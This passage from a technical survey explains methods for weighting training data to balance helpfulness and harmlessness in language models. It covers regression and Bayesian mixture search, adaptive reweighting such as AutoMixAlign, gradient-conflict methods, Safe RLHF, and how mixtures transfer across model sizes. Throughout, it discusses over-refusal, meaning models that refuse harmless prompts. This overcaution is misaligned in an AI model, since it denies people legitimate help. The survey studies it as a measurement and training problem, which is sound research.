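Each coefficient $b_i$ gives the benefit of a larger share of dataset $i$. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard pretraining experiment, in which RegMix trains 512 models of 1 million parameters each to choose a mixture for a model of 1 billion. The larger model averaged 47.4% on 13 tests, compared with 44.8% for mixture weights chosen by hand.

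A straight-line function, however, always has its best value at a corner, where one dataset has all the weight. Fitted to the six invented scores above, it would predict the highest score for a mixture with no refusals or lookalikes, although that mixture scored 50 and two others scored higher. RegMix can instead use decision trees, whose best predicted mixture can lie anywhere.

The *data mixing law* uses an exponential curve. It predicts the loss on each kind of validation data separately:

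$$\hat L_i=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,w_j\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is a lower bound on the loss, $k_i$ sets the scale, and $t_{ij}$ is the effect of dataset $j$ on the loss for data of kind $i$. A negative $t_{ij}$ means that more of dataset $j$ lowers that loss. The corner problem remains when minimising a single loss, because the exponential is smallest where the linear sum inside it is smallest. Adding several losses can remove it. For example, if the helpfulness and harmlessness losses are $1+e^{-2w}$ and $1+e^{-2(1-w)}$, where $w$ is the share of helpfulness data, their sum is 3.14 at either extreme but 2.74 at an even split.

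Very different mixtures can perform about equally well. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compares RegMix with a newer method on pretraining data. RegMix gave 0.87 of the weight to a collection of web pages and 0.02 to Wikipedia, while the newer method gave them 0.59 and 0.31. The paper attributes RegMix's weights to overfitting to the validation data. Yet the resulting models averaged 48.22% and 48.50% on the benchmarks, so on this evidence the difference in weights hardly mattered. A search that reports weights to two decimal places may have found only one of many mixtures that perform about equally well.

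### Choosing the next trial

RegMix draws all its trial mixtures in advance. Bayesian optimisation chooses them one at a time, using what the earlier trials revealed. It usually relies on a *Gaussian process*, which makes no assumption about the shape of the curve except that similar mixtures get similar scores. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues measure the similarity of two mixtures $w$ and $w'$ by

$$K(w,w')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w-w'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

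where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\ell=0.2$, mixtures of 80:20 and 70:30 have a similarity of 0.78, but 80:20 and 30:70 have a similarity of only 0.002, so a trial of one says almost nothing about the other. For any untried mixture the process gives a predicted score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is small near past trials and large far from them.

The next trial is the mixture with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it should beat the best score so far, $y^*$, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

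$$\text{EI}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,y-y^*)\big]=(\mu-y^*)\,\Phi(z)+s\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-y^*}{s}$$

$\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and $\varphi$ is its density. Suppose the best score so far is 62. A mixture close to the current best has a predicted score of 62.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an expected improvement of 0.54. A mixture unlike any tried so far has a predicted score of 61 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives an expected improvement of 0.76. The method tries the second mixture, even though it will probably score below 62, because it has a better chance of a large gain. When the budget runs out, the developer takes the mixture with the highest predicted score.

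Chen, Ouyang and colleagues tested this on instruction tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the 17 Tülu 3 datasets, with 200,000 examples per run, and released the results of all 460 runs. The project took 13,119 GPU hours, but others can now test a search method by looking up recorded scores instead of training models. They drew the mixtures from a distribution based on Tülu 3's weights, so the search still started from human judgement.

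A version of their method that also chooses the size of each trial model found its best mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model more than five times as fast as RegMix did. The possible gain was small, however, because scores in that comparison ranged only from about 58.9% to 59.4%. A related method, *Data Mixture Optimization*, also varies the length of the trial runs, and its developers built their simulator from 472 pretraining runs.

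### A loss formula for instruction tuning

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, designed their method for instruction tuning from the start. They doubt that the best weights for a small model suit a larger one with a different pretraining history. So they run the trials on the model they want to train and save computation by using very little data. Their formula for the validation loss on domain $i$ is

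$$L_i\approx C_i\big(N_i+k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i$$

- $N_i$ is the number of training tokens from domain $i$, and $N$ is the total from all domains.
- $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ is the *effective data transferred*: the number of tokens from domain $i$ that would help as much as all the tokens from other domains do.
- $\beta_i$ sets how fast the loss falls as data is added, $C_i$ sets the scale, and $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data removes.

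The formula avoids the corner problem because each extra token helps less than the one before. When the best mixture uses several domains, moving a token from one to another doesn't lower the predicted loss. Li and colleagues prove that the predicted total loss is convex in the weights, so a standard solver can find its minimum. The name of another of their theorems, "No Domains Left Behind", overstates the result. The theorem rules out giving no data to a domain that would benefit more than the others, but it doesn't guarantee good results in any domain.

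To fit the formula for three domains, they first train on 660,000 tokens each of instruction-following, mathematics and code. They then vary one domain at a time, using a third, half, twice or three times as many tokens and keeping the other two fixed. This takes 13 runs on about 29 million tokens in total, not counting repeated passes. They put the fitted parameters and the intended data budget into the formula and solve for the mixture weights.

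The fitting step looks fragile. Each domain has five parameters and only five measured losses, which leaves no measurement to test the formula. The researchers also keep the amount of data from other domains fixed while fitting a domain's curve, so the whole transfer term is a single constant. Many pairs of $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ give the same constant, so the trials can't identify the correct pair, although the choice affects the prediction for a larger budget. If sizes are in tokens, as the paper defines them, the parameters printed for Llama 3.2 3B make 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code equivalent to about 340 tokens of instruction-following data, so transfer would hardly affect the weights.

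The predicted mixtures were still good. Li and colleagues compared them with the best of 21 mixtures from a grid search, using *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table shows how far the predicted mixtures' average perplexity over the three domains exceeded the lowest in the grid.

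| Model | 5 million tokens | 20 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The average gap of 0.66% matches only the overall perplexity, although the abstract describes it as a gap in each domain's loss. For Llama 3.1 8B at 200 million tokens, the gap to the best result for each domain was 1.7% to 3.6%. The average gap over the four models also rises with the data budget, from 0.3% to 0.6% to 1.1%, although Li and colleagues write that it does not grow much. One would expect this rise when a curve fitted to a few million tokens is extended a long way.

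They went on to reweight the Tülu 3 data. For Llama 3.1 70B, their method moved most of the weight away from mathematics:

| Domain | Original share | New share | Original perplexity | New perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.4% | 19.3% | 3.53 | 3.41 |
| Knowledge recall | 5.8% | 16.9% | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| Mathematics | 57.8% | 12.8% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Code | 13.3% | 10.1% | 1.68 | 1.64 |
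| Precise instruction-following | 2.1% | 15.6% | 2.17 | 2.06 |
| Safety | 4.7% | 25.3% | 2.21 | 2.23 |

The average score on six tests rose from 61.1 to 63.8, but a mixture with equal shares of tokens, which needs no search, scored 63.6. The improvement over the original also comes entirely from one coding test, where the score rose from 44.5 to 68.3 even though the share of code fell. The average over the other five tests dropped by about 1.5 points. The original 70B model had scored lower on that coding test than an 8B model trained on the same proportions, so something other than coding ability may have lowered its score.

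In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the best mixture for medical questions alone. The mixture they found was 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical data, and it scored 76.8%, against 76.4% for medical data only. The difference is tiny, but general instructions could apparently replace two-thirds of the medical data without loss. A developer who wants a safer model likewise can't assume that the mixture with the most safety data is best.

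### Following the gradient

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, get by with one trial model. Their method treats the mixture weights as loss weights, which have the same effect on average, and adjusts them during the trial run. After a training step with learning rate $\eta$, the effect of weight $w_i$ on the validation loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i}=-\eta\;\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla L_i$$

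The dot product measures how far the gradient of dataset $i$ points in the same direction as the validation gradient. Suppose the validation gradient is $(1,0)$. A dataset with gradient $(0.8,0.6)$ has a dot product of $0.8$, so its weight rises. A gradient of $(-0.5,0.9)$ gives $-0.5$, so the weight falls, and a gradient of $(0,1)$ gives $0$, so the weight doesn't change. The weights at the end of the trial become the mixture for the full run.

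Tan and colleagues tested this on instruction tuning with eight sources, including mathematics, code, dialogue and science. They searched for a mixture with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using two mathematics benchmarks as the target, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The search took 2.2 GPU hours with FastMix and 115.9 with RegMix. RegMix trained 64 trial models at about 1.8 GPU hours each, so nearly all of the difference comes from FastMix training only one. FastMix also scored highest, averaging 65.4 over four tests of mathematics, coding and science, while the next best method scored 59.9. RegMix may have been at a disadvantage because it normally uses 512 trial models, which the researchers' computing cluster could not support at this model size.

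Tan and colleagues report several problems with using FastMix outside academic datasets. The method is greedy, meaning it looks only one step ahead. On industrial data, a penalty meant to stop the weights collapsing onto a few sources worked poorly, and a strict limit on repetition, such as three times a dataset's original size, worked better. The most important problem for alignment is that FastMix needs a target with a gradient, and neither a benchmark's accuracy nor a judge's verdict on whether an answer is harmful has one. Tan and colleagues tried to estimate gradients for such targets by making small changes and measuring how the score changed, but this rarely converged. They advise using the loss on good example answers instead.

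### Low loss and balanced behaviour

The main objection to using these methods for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty is that they mostly minimise validation loss or maximise capability scores. A low loss on refusal data does not guarantee that a model refuses the right requests.

Loss is an average over tokens. In a refusal of 20 tokens, the first token may almost entirely determine whether the model refuses. If training raises the probability of that token from 0.6 to 0.9, the average loss on the answer falls by only 0.02. Learning the standard wording of the other 19 tokens could lower it far more. A validation set of refusals also can't be used to measure over-refusal, because it contains no requests that the model should answer. Adding ordinary tasks helps only a little, since few of them look dangerous.

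Li and colleagues' own results show that a new mixture can lower loss and still worsen test scores. In the 70B model, perplexity on precise instruction-following fell from 2.17 to 2.06 with the new weights, but the IFEval score also fell, from 65.3 to 51.2. They suspect overfitting, because the new mixture repeats a small dataset many times. On Orca, a second collection of instruction data, their weights gave the same model slightly lower perplexity than the other three mixtures did, but its average score on three tests was 54.8, against 57.2 with the original proportions.

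For safety, the mismatch ran the other way, with the score rising from 47.4 to 52.7 even though perplexity on safety data was slightly higher. The new mixture contained more than five times the share of safety data. The safety score is the average of ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, neither of which measures how often a model wrongly refuses. This is a serious omission for a mixture that is one-quarter safety data, since Bianchi and colleagues saw heavy over-refusal with only 9%.

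A search can also produce a mixture that is weak in areas its target leaves out. The ZTE team searched over mathematics, code and science. After instruction tuning, their reasoning model beat Qwen's own version of the same size on all three mathematics tests and on coding, but scored 66.5 on IFEval to Qwen's 85.0. The search included no measure that would have revealed this gap, though the team expected later reinforcement learning to close much of it.

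Trial runs can be scored on behaviour instead of validation loss, with separate scores for harmful answers, over-refusal and honesty. RegMix and Bayesian optimisation allow this because they need only a number for each trial, but behaviour scores are noisy. If a trial model refuses 10% of 200 harmless prompts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the search can't tell a true rate of 10% from one of 12%. Validation loss is much steadier because it averages over many thousands of tokens, which helps explain why researchers like it. A search for a balanced assistant therefore needs larger test sets or more trials than a search for a low loss.

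### Which average to maximise

With several scores, a developer still has to combine them into one, and the choice of average decides the balance. Take three mixtures with these invented scores:

| Mixture | Helpfulness | Safe answers | Harmless prompts answered | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 98 | 40 | **72.7** | 67.9 | 40 |
| Q | 70 | 85 | 62 | 72.3 | **71.7** | 62 |
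| R | 66 | 70 | 66 | 67.3 | 67.3 | **66** |

P has the highest arithmetic mean, even though it refuses most of the harmless prompts, because a point gained on one goal makes up for a point lost on any other. Q has the highest geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores). The geometric mean depends on percentage changes, so adding a point to a score of 40 raises it twice as much as adding a point to a score of 80. R has the highest minimum score and the most even results, but it gives an unsafe answer to 30% of harmful requests.

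None of these ways of combining scores is neutral. The arithmetic mean depends on the scale of each test. Judging by the lowest score depends on it even more, since the goal with the hardest test will determine the choice of mixture even if the model does well on that goal by other standards. Measuring each goal's shortfall from a specialist model, as AutoMixAlign does, reduces that problem. A developer can also weight the goals, as Li and colleagues' formula allows, by multiplying each domain's loss by a chosen factor. The developer then has to judge how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, because trial runs can't settle that.

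Most of the searches described here used a plain average of scores, which can hide large losses on individual tests. Among the 7-billion-parameter models that Chen, Ouyang and colleagues trained, the mixture with the best overall average was near the very bottom on one coding test, and on several tests the worst mixture overall clearly beat the best one. The researchers suggest that developers who care about particular results, such as safety, may need a more robust measure than the mean. For its general assistant, the ZTE team chose a mixture that scored 77.1 on IFEval over a variant with extra instruction-following data that scored 82.3, because the chosen mixture had a higher average over all the benchmarks.

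Xu and colleagues conclude that a search method that works for one target may not work for another, because the same data can rank differently under an average target than under a worst-case one. Nearly all published comparisons of these methods use losses or capability tests. A developer using such a method to balance refusals against helpfulness has good reason to include an even split and the current hand-chosen mixture among the trials, and to keep the predicted mixture only if it beats both on tests of harm and over-refusal.

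## Changing the weights during training

A search over trial runs fixes the mixture before the main run starts, but the best mixture changes as the model learns. Bai and colleagues, for example, raised the share of helpfulness prompts by hand when their model had learned harmlessness sooner than helpfulness. Adaptive methods make such corrections automatically, usually at every training step, based on a measure of how far the model is from each goal.

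### Attending to the worst goal

Many adaptive methods descend from *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises an average loss over all groups of data, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=\min_\theta\,\max_w\,\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The right-hand side also suggests a training procedure in which each step raises the weights of the groups with high losses, then updates the model with the new weights.

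Comparing raw losses is misleading when some data is harder to fit. Suppose the helpfulness loss is stuck at 0.6 because labellers disagree, while the harmlessness loss is 0.5 and could fall to 0.1. Group DRO would keep giving more weight to the helpfulness data because its loss is higher, even though only the harmlessness loss can still fall. This is a realistic worry with labels as noisy as those in HH-RLHF.

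The usual remedy is to compare *excess losses*. A group's excess loss is the gap between the model's loss and that of a reference model, which shows what loss is achievable. DoReMi, a pretraining method, uses excess losses to choose its mixture. *AutoMixAlign* describes it as raising the weights of text sources with large excess losses during a preliminary run, then averaging those weights and keeping them fixed while training the final model.

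### How AutoMixAlign sets the weights

*AutoMixAlign*, which a team mostly from Amazon presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, brings the idea to preference data and keeps changing the weights throughout the main run. The researchers first train a specialist model on each dataset with DPO and record its loss on every pair in that dataset. They then train one generalist model to match all the specialists. For a pair $z$ from dataset $i$, the *clipped excess loss* is

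$$e_i(z;\theta)=\max\big\{\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta^i),\;0\big\}$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, $\theta$ is the generalist and $\theta^i$ is the specialist. The training objective is to make the largest average clipped excess as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_i\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}e_i(z;\theta)$$

The clipping applies to each pair separately. If the generalist is 0.3 worse than the specialist on one pair and 0.3 better on another, the average excess is zero without clipping and 0.15 with it, so training continues on the pair where the generalist is behind. Pairs on which the generalist matches or beats the specialist contribute nothing to the update, which discourages overfitting. Clipping each dataset's average instead would be closer to the original aim, but small batches would then give a biased estimate of the gradient.

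The weights follow from the average clipped excess $\bar e_i$ in the current batch. With $k$ datasets, the update is

$$q_i\leftarrow\frac{q_i\,\exp(\eta\,\bar e_i)}{\sum_j q_j\,\exp(\eta\,\bar e_j)},\qquad w_i=(1-c)\,q_i+\frac{c}{k}$$

The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move, and $c$ guarantees every dataset a minimum weight. The experiments use $\eta=1$ and $c=0.1$.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness start with equal weights and have average excesses of 0.4 and 0.1. The exponentials are 1.492 and 1.105, so $q$ becomes 0.574 and 0.426, and the weights for the next step are 0.567 and 0.433. If the excesses stayed the same for ten steps, the helpfulness weight would reach 0.907. It could never exceed 0.95, because the harmlessness weight is always at least 0.05. In practice, the extra weight should reduce the helpfulness excess, and the weights stop changing once the two excesses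 are equal.

This is the reweighting version, which draws equally from all datasets and uses $w_i$ as objective weights. A resampling version uses $w_i$ as mixture weights, so it does not spend computation on data with little weight. It also divides $\bar e_i$ by $q_i$ in the exponent, a correction borrowed from an algorithm for learning about options tried only occasionally. With this correction, the helpfulness weight in the example would jump to 0.631 after one step.

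The division also changes where the weights settle. If the excesses stayed at 0.4 and 0.1, the reweighting version would raise the weight on helpfulness to its maximum. The resampling rule, as printed, would bring $q$ to 0.8 and 0.2, in proportion to the excesses, so it favours the goal with the largest excess without reducing the others to almost nothing.

Resampling has a clear advantage over reweighting when many datasets differ in size. The researchers combined 10,000 harmlessness pairs with ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs, treating each copy as a separate task. The reweighting version drew equally from all eleven tasks, so one pass included only about 1,136 harmlessness pairs, and at most 90% of its answers on ToxiGen were non-toxic. The resampling version drew more harmlessness pairs, and its share of non-toxic answers quickly approached 100%.

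A convergence theorem for the resampling version shows that the worst dataset's loss, averaged over the run, comes within a chosen error of the lowest worst-case loss any parameters could achieve. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps. The proof assumes that no loss exceeds 1 and that the learner has *low regret*, meaning that its total loss stays close to that of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight, whatever order the datasets come in. The paper's example of such a learner is linear regression, which has a convex loss.

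A language model trained with DPO generally satisfies neither assumption, because its loss is not convex in the parameters and has no upper limit. The proof also leaves out the comparison with specialists and uses gentler settings than the experiments. Half of its sampling is uniform, compared with a tenth in the experiments, and its $\eta$ for two datasets is 1/8, compared with 1. The theorem is a reason to try the update, but it doesn't guarantee the result for a language model.

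### Three experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model

The researchers tested both versions on Zephyr, a model that had already been instruction-tuned. Their helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback or from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. They added coding preferences from CodeUltraFeedback, harmlessness preferences from SafeRLHF, or both. The table gives average scores over IFEval and AlpacaEval, plus two programming tests and ToxiGen where they apply.

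| Method | Chatbot Arena and coding | UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF | Chatbot Arena, coding and SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Pooled data | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Average of specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| Adaptive resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

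Neither pooling the datasets nor sampling equally from each is reliably better. With UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, equal sampling more than doubled the AlpacaEval score compared with pooling. With three datasets, it lowered the average score by six points, because the scores on the two programming tests fell from 50.0 to 27.7 and from 54.9 to 37.8. That experiment also replaced UltraFeedback with Chatbot Arena, so the coding data may not be the only reason the results differed. A developer could hardly have known in advance which method to use.

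Both adaptive versions beat both simple rules in all three experiments, but the size of the lead varies greatly. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 9.42%" is the 9.42-point gap between adaptive reweighting and equal sampling with three datasets. The lead over pooled data in that setting is 3.4 points.

Adaptive resampling's lead over equal sampling nearly disappears in the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness alone. It scored 44.55 on IFEval against 44.18, a difference of two prompts, and 16.88 on AlpacaEval against 15.51, a difference of about one standard error of a single score. The researchers evaluated only one model per method, so this experiment gives almost no evidence that changing the weights during training works better than keeping them equal.

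Where the method does help, the changing weights are only part of the reason. The researchers also ran the three-dataset experiment with the clipping or the adaptive sampling removed, which gives these averages:

| | Ordinary DPO gradient | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 44.96 | 52.05 |
| Adaptive sampling | 51.42 | 53.18 |

The full method scores eight points higher than equal sampling. Clipping alone recovers seven of those points, and adaptive sampling without clipping recovers six. The two seem to reduce much the same problem, which the researchers identify as overfitting the coding data. Without clipping, the generalist's loss on that data fell below the specialist's within half a pass. A developer who samples equally and stops training on pairs the model has already learned might therefore get most of the benefit without adaptive weights.

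It is also unclear whether the weights need to change during training or only need to be well chosen. When the researchers fixed them at their averages from an adaptive run, the reweighting version scored 54.09, almost the same as the 54.38 with changing weights. The resampling version did worse with fixed weights, scoring 50.70 against 53.18. The researchers did not search for the best fixed mixture, so the main comparison is with two untuned rules. A mixture chosen by regression or Bayesian optimisation would have been a much stronger baseline.

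Adaptive resampling takes about twice the training steps of an ordinary DPO run, because the specialists together pass over all the data once for every pass the generalist makes. This ratio does not grow with the number of datasets, and developers can train the specialists in parallel. With the same number of steps, a developer could instead try both simple rules and keep the better model. That would have scored 35.47, 53.21 and 50.95 in the three experiments, which is 4.7, 0.6 and 2.2 points below adaptive resampling.

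The safety evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Every method that used SafeRLHF scored close to the maximum on ToxiGen, so a third of the average in the two-goal experiment barely differed between them. With three datasets, adaptive reweighting had the highest average but also the most toxic answers of the methods in the table that used SafeRLHF, about 4% compared with 0.1% for pooled data. The researchers did not test over-refusal or honesty.

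A more serious problem is that the objective can't reflect a developer's priorities. If no model can match both specialists, the method reduces whichever excess in DPO loss is larger. An excess of 0.2 on harmlessness data counts as much as an excess of 0.2 on helpfulness data, although the first could mean dangerous instructions and the second a dull email. The developer could set priorities by multiplying each excess by a chosen factor, but would then be choosing objective weights again.

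### Gradients that point in different directions

Gradient-conflict methods compare the directions in which the goals would change the parameters, rather than the progress made on each goal, and try to avoid steps that improve one goal at another's expense. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) uses the shortest possible weighted average of the gradients. For the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, the weights are equal and the average is $(0.2,0.4)$. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses by the same amount. If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves every goal, and the algorithm stops.

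Equal progress is not always desirable. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is $(4,0)$ and the harmlessness gradient is $(0,1)$, so the helpfulness loss could fall much faster. MGDA puts 16/17 of the weight on harmlessness, for a combined gradient of about $(0.24,0.94)$, and again lowers both losses at the same rate. A goal with a small gradient, perhaps because the model has nearly finished learning it, therefore slows progress on the others.

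*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, or GAPO, from Li and colleagues, fixes this by dividing each gradient by its length before combining them. The gradients in the example become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the combined step is $(0.5,0.5)$, and the helpfulness loss now falls four times as fast as the harmlessness loss. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculate the gradients only for the model's last layer.

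On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, a Mistral 7B model trained with GAPO gave harmless answers 83.8% of the time and had a helpfulness score of 7.48, compared with 79.6% and 7.34 for plain MGDA. The reward models that produced these scores had also guided the training, so the comparison favours whichever method exploits them best. GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, rated the GAPO model above the starting model on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

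Another version of GAPO lets the developer weight the goals, so it can be compared with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards. GAPO generally did better at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. This result is more favourable to gradient methods than what Xin and colleagues found in translation, but it is not decisive.

RACO, the method that Chen and colleagues built on DPO losses, stays closer to the developer's weights. It starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction in a direction that is better for the goal losing out. The correction's length is a fixed fraction of the weighted gradient's length. For example, gradients of $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$ with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a weighted gradient of $(0.68,0.16)$. A fraction of 0.5 changes this to about $(0.47,0.44)$, and a small step against the corrected gradient improves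 both goals.

In training, such corrections tended to favour the lower-priority goal too strongly. RACO therefore caps each goal's part in the correction at the developer's weight for that goal. On a summarisation task, the cap helped most when the weights were very unequal.

To test RACO on safety, Chen and colleagues used it to train four Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on BeaverTails. GPT-5.1 then compared their answers with those from two rival methods, giving priority to harmlessness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons in all eight pairings of model and rival method. At 0.5, it won less than half in three of the eight pairings, though never less than 47%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, for which the standard error is about 5.5 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. RACO looks most useful when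 a developer gives helpfulness most of the weight but still wants to preserve harmlessness.

All of these methods produce one compromise per training run. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) instead varies the weights during training so that users can choose the balance afterwards. Its method, LambdaMix, trains a small add-on module for each goal. At each step, the same weights determine how much of each module the model uses and how much each goal's reward counts.

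On Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, LambdaMix achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than every rival method. For each setting of a rival, some setting of LambdaMix did at least as well on both measures and better on one. The rivals included DynamicRW and ParetoPO, two recent methods that adjust reward weights automatically. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a method that routes requests between specialist modules covered a wider range of good trade-offs.

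### Requiring a level of safety

A weight of 0.3 on harmlessness says little about how often the finished model will do harm. Constraint methods let developers state the level they require and leave the weight to the training program. Safe RLHF, published in 2023, introduced a widely used version for helpfulness and harmlessness. It trains a *cost model* to score how harmful an answer is, then maximises helpfulness while requiring the cost to stay at or below zero. In effect, the language model's reward is

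$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness score and $c$ is the cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ is an objective weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Li and colleagues found a weakness in this scheme when they used Safe RLHF as a baseline for GAPO. Their Mistral model's helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but its share of harmless answers fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. They suspect that the starting model was already close to the limit, so $\lambda$ fell quickly and training put little weight on harm. The test scores support this explanation. About three in ten of the starting model's answers were harmful, yet its average cost was −1.78, well below zero, because very safe answers offset the harmful ones. A stricter limit might have helped, but a developer would have had to notice the problem first.

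Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, avoid such offsetting by setting a requirement for every prompt. They start from a helpful but unsafe model and try to keep its behaviour on ordinary prompts, subject to two conditions:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)\ge\varepsilon_U\ \text{ for every unsafe }x,\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)\le\varepsilon_H\ \text{ for every safe }x$$

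If the required refusal probability is 0.8, a model that refuses one unsafe prompt with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.61 meets the requirement on average but fails it on the second prompt. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, which grows while the model violates that prompt's condition. This shifts weight to the hardest individual prompts rather than to a whole dataset. An additional squared penalty on violations makes training more stable, and storing one number per prompt takes almost no memory.

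They tested this by fine-tuning a Llama 7B model on Alpaca instructions and about 12,000 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails. With the pointwise requirement, the model refused 99.8% of new harmful prompts and had a 45.0% win rate on AlpacaEval against the model it started from, where 50% would mean no loss of helpfulness. When the requirement applied to the average and was strict enough to reach 100% refusals, the win rate was 41.2%. The pointwise method lost about five points of helpfulness instead of nine, with nearly the same refusal rate.

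Hounie and colleagues' method can also relax the requirement for prompts where enforcing it would hurt performance too much, but safety then falls quickly. At the loosest setting, the model kept a win rate of 49.9% but refused only 21% of harmful prompts. When the requirement applied only on average across prompts, the model refused 39.7% at a win rate of 49.6%, so this option was competitive for a developer willing to accept much less safety.

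Unlike the weighting methods, the condition on safe prompts limits over-refusal directly. But the safe prompts came from Alpaca, and few of them resemble harmful requests, so the condition applied mostly where the model was unlikely to refuse anyway. The researchers also taught the model stock refusals and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Kim and Kim's results suggest that this kind of training would make the model refuse many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which AlpacaEval would not reveal.

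Even a requirement on every training prompt does not guarantee safety on new ones. In early trials by Hounie and colleagues with PKU-SafeRLHF, the pointwise conditions changed the model's behaviour on the training data but made almost no difference on held-out prompts. They then switched to BeaverTails examples that at least three annotators had labelled unanimously.

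## Whether the best mixture carries over to other model sizes

Searching for a mixture costs far less on a small model than on a large one, but the saving is worthwhile only if the result also suits the large model. Developers who say that mixtures "transfer" between sizes may mean any of three things:

- The same mixture is best at every size.
- Mixtures rank in much the same order at every size.
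- Larger models are less sensitive to the mixture, so an imperfect choice costs them less.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. Here are invented scores for two models, each trained with five different shares of safety data:

| Safety share | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 74 |
| 10% | 57 | 77 |
| 20% | 63 | **79** |
| 30% | **66** | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 75 |

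The best share is 30% for the small model and 20% for the large one, but the mixtures rank similarly for both, with a rank correlation of 0.8 (identical rankings would give 1). The choice of mixture also affects the large model less, with scores spanning 5 points compared with 16 for the small model. Using the small model's best share of 30% for the large model would lower the large model's score by only one point.

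Rank correlations can mislead in two ways. If the choice of mixture hardly affects a large model's scores, noise will largely determine their order, and the correlation will be low even though any of the mixtures would do. The correlation across many mixtures can also be high even when the order changes among the few best, which are the only ones a developer would use.

### Safety data in Llama 3

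Meta tested this directly with alignment data when it built Llama 3 in 2024. It fine-tuned models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on mixtures that differed in the balance of safety and helpfulness data, then measured each model's violation rate and false refusal rate. The violation rate is how often an answer breaks the safety policy. The false refusal rate is how often the model refuses a harmless prompt, such as one asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta's internal tests had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

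The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to be about as safe. The 70B model also achieved better combinations of the two rates. The developers attribute this to its greater ability to tell harmful requests from borderline ones. Their explanation fits the theory that models over-refuse because they represent the two kinds of request too similarly. The results also agree with Anthropic's finding that preference models became less sensitive to the mixture as they grew from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

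The best mixture for reaching a given violation rate therefore differed between the 8B and 70B models. Using the 70B model's mixture would leave the 8B model less safe than intended, while using the 8B model's mixture would probably make the 70B model refuse more harmless requests than necessary, since extra safety data usually has that effect. Meta's developers report which model needed a larger share of safety data but not how much larger, so one model's share can't be calculated from the other's.

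Meta's developers found that model size mattered in DPO as well. They searched for the best ratio of harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts, and ended up using different safety mixes for different sizes. Borderline prompts complicate any rule about the safety share, because a small model that refuses too much might need more of them rather than fewer examples of refusals. The developers also found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity, so a share measured with one dataset may be wrong for a cleaner one, even at the same model size.

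### Thomson's search on a small and a large model

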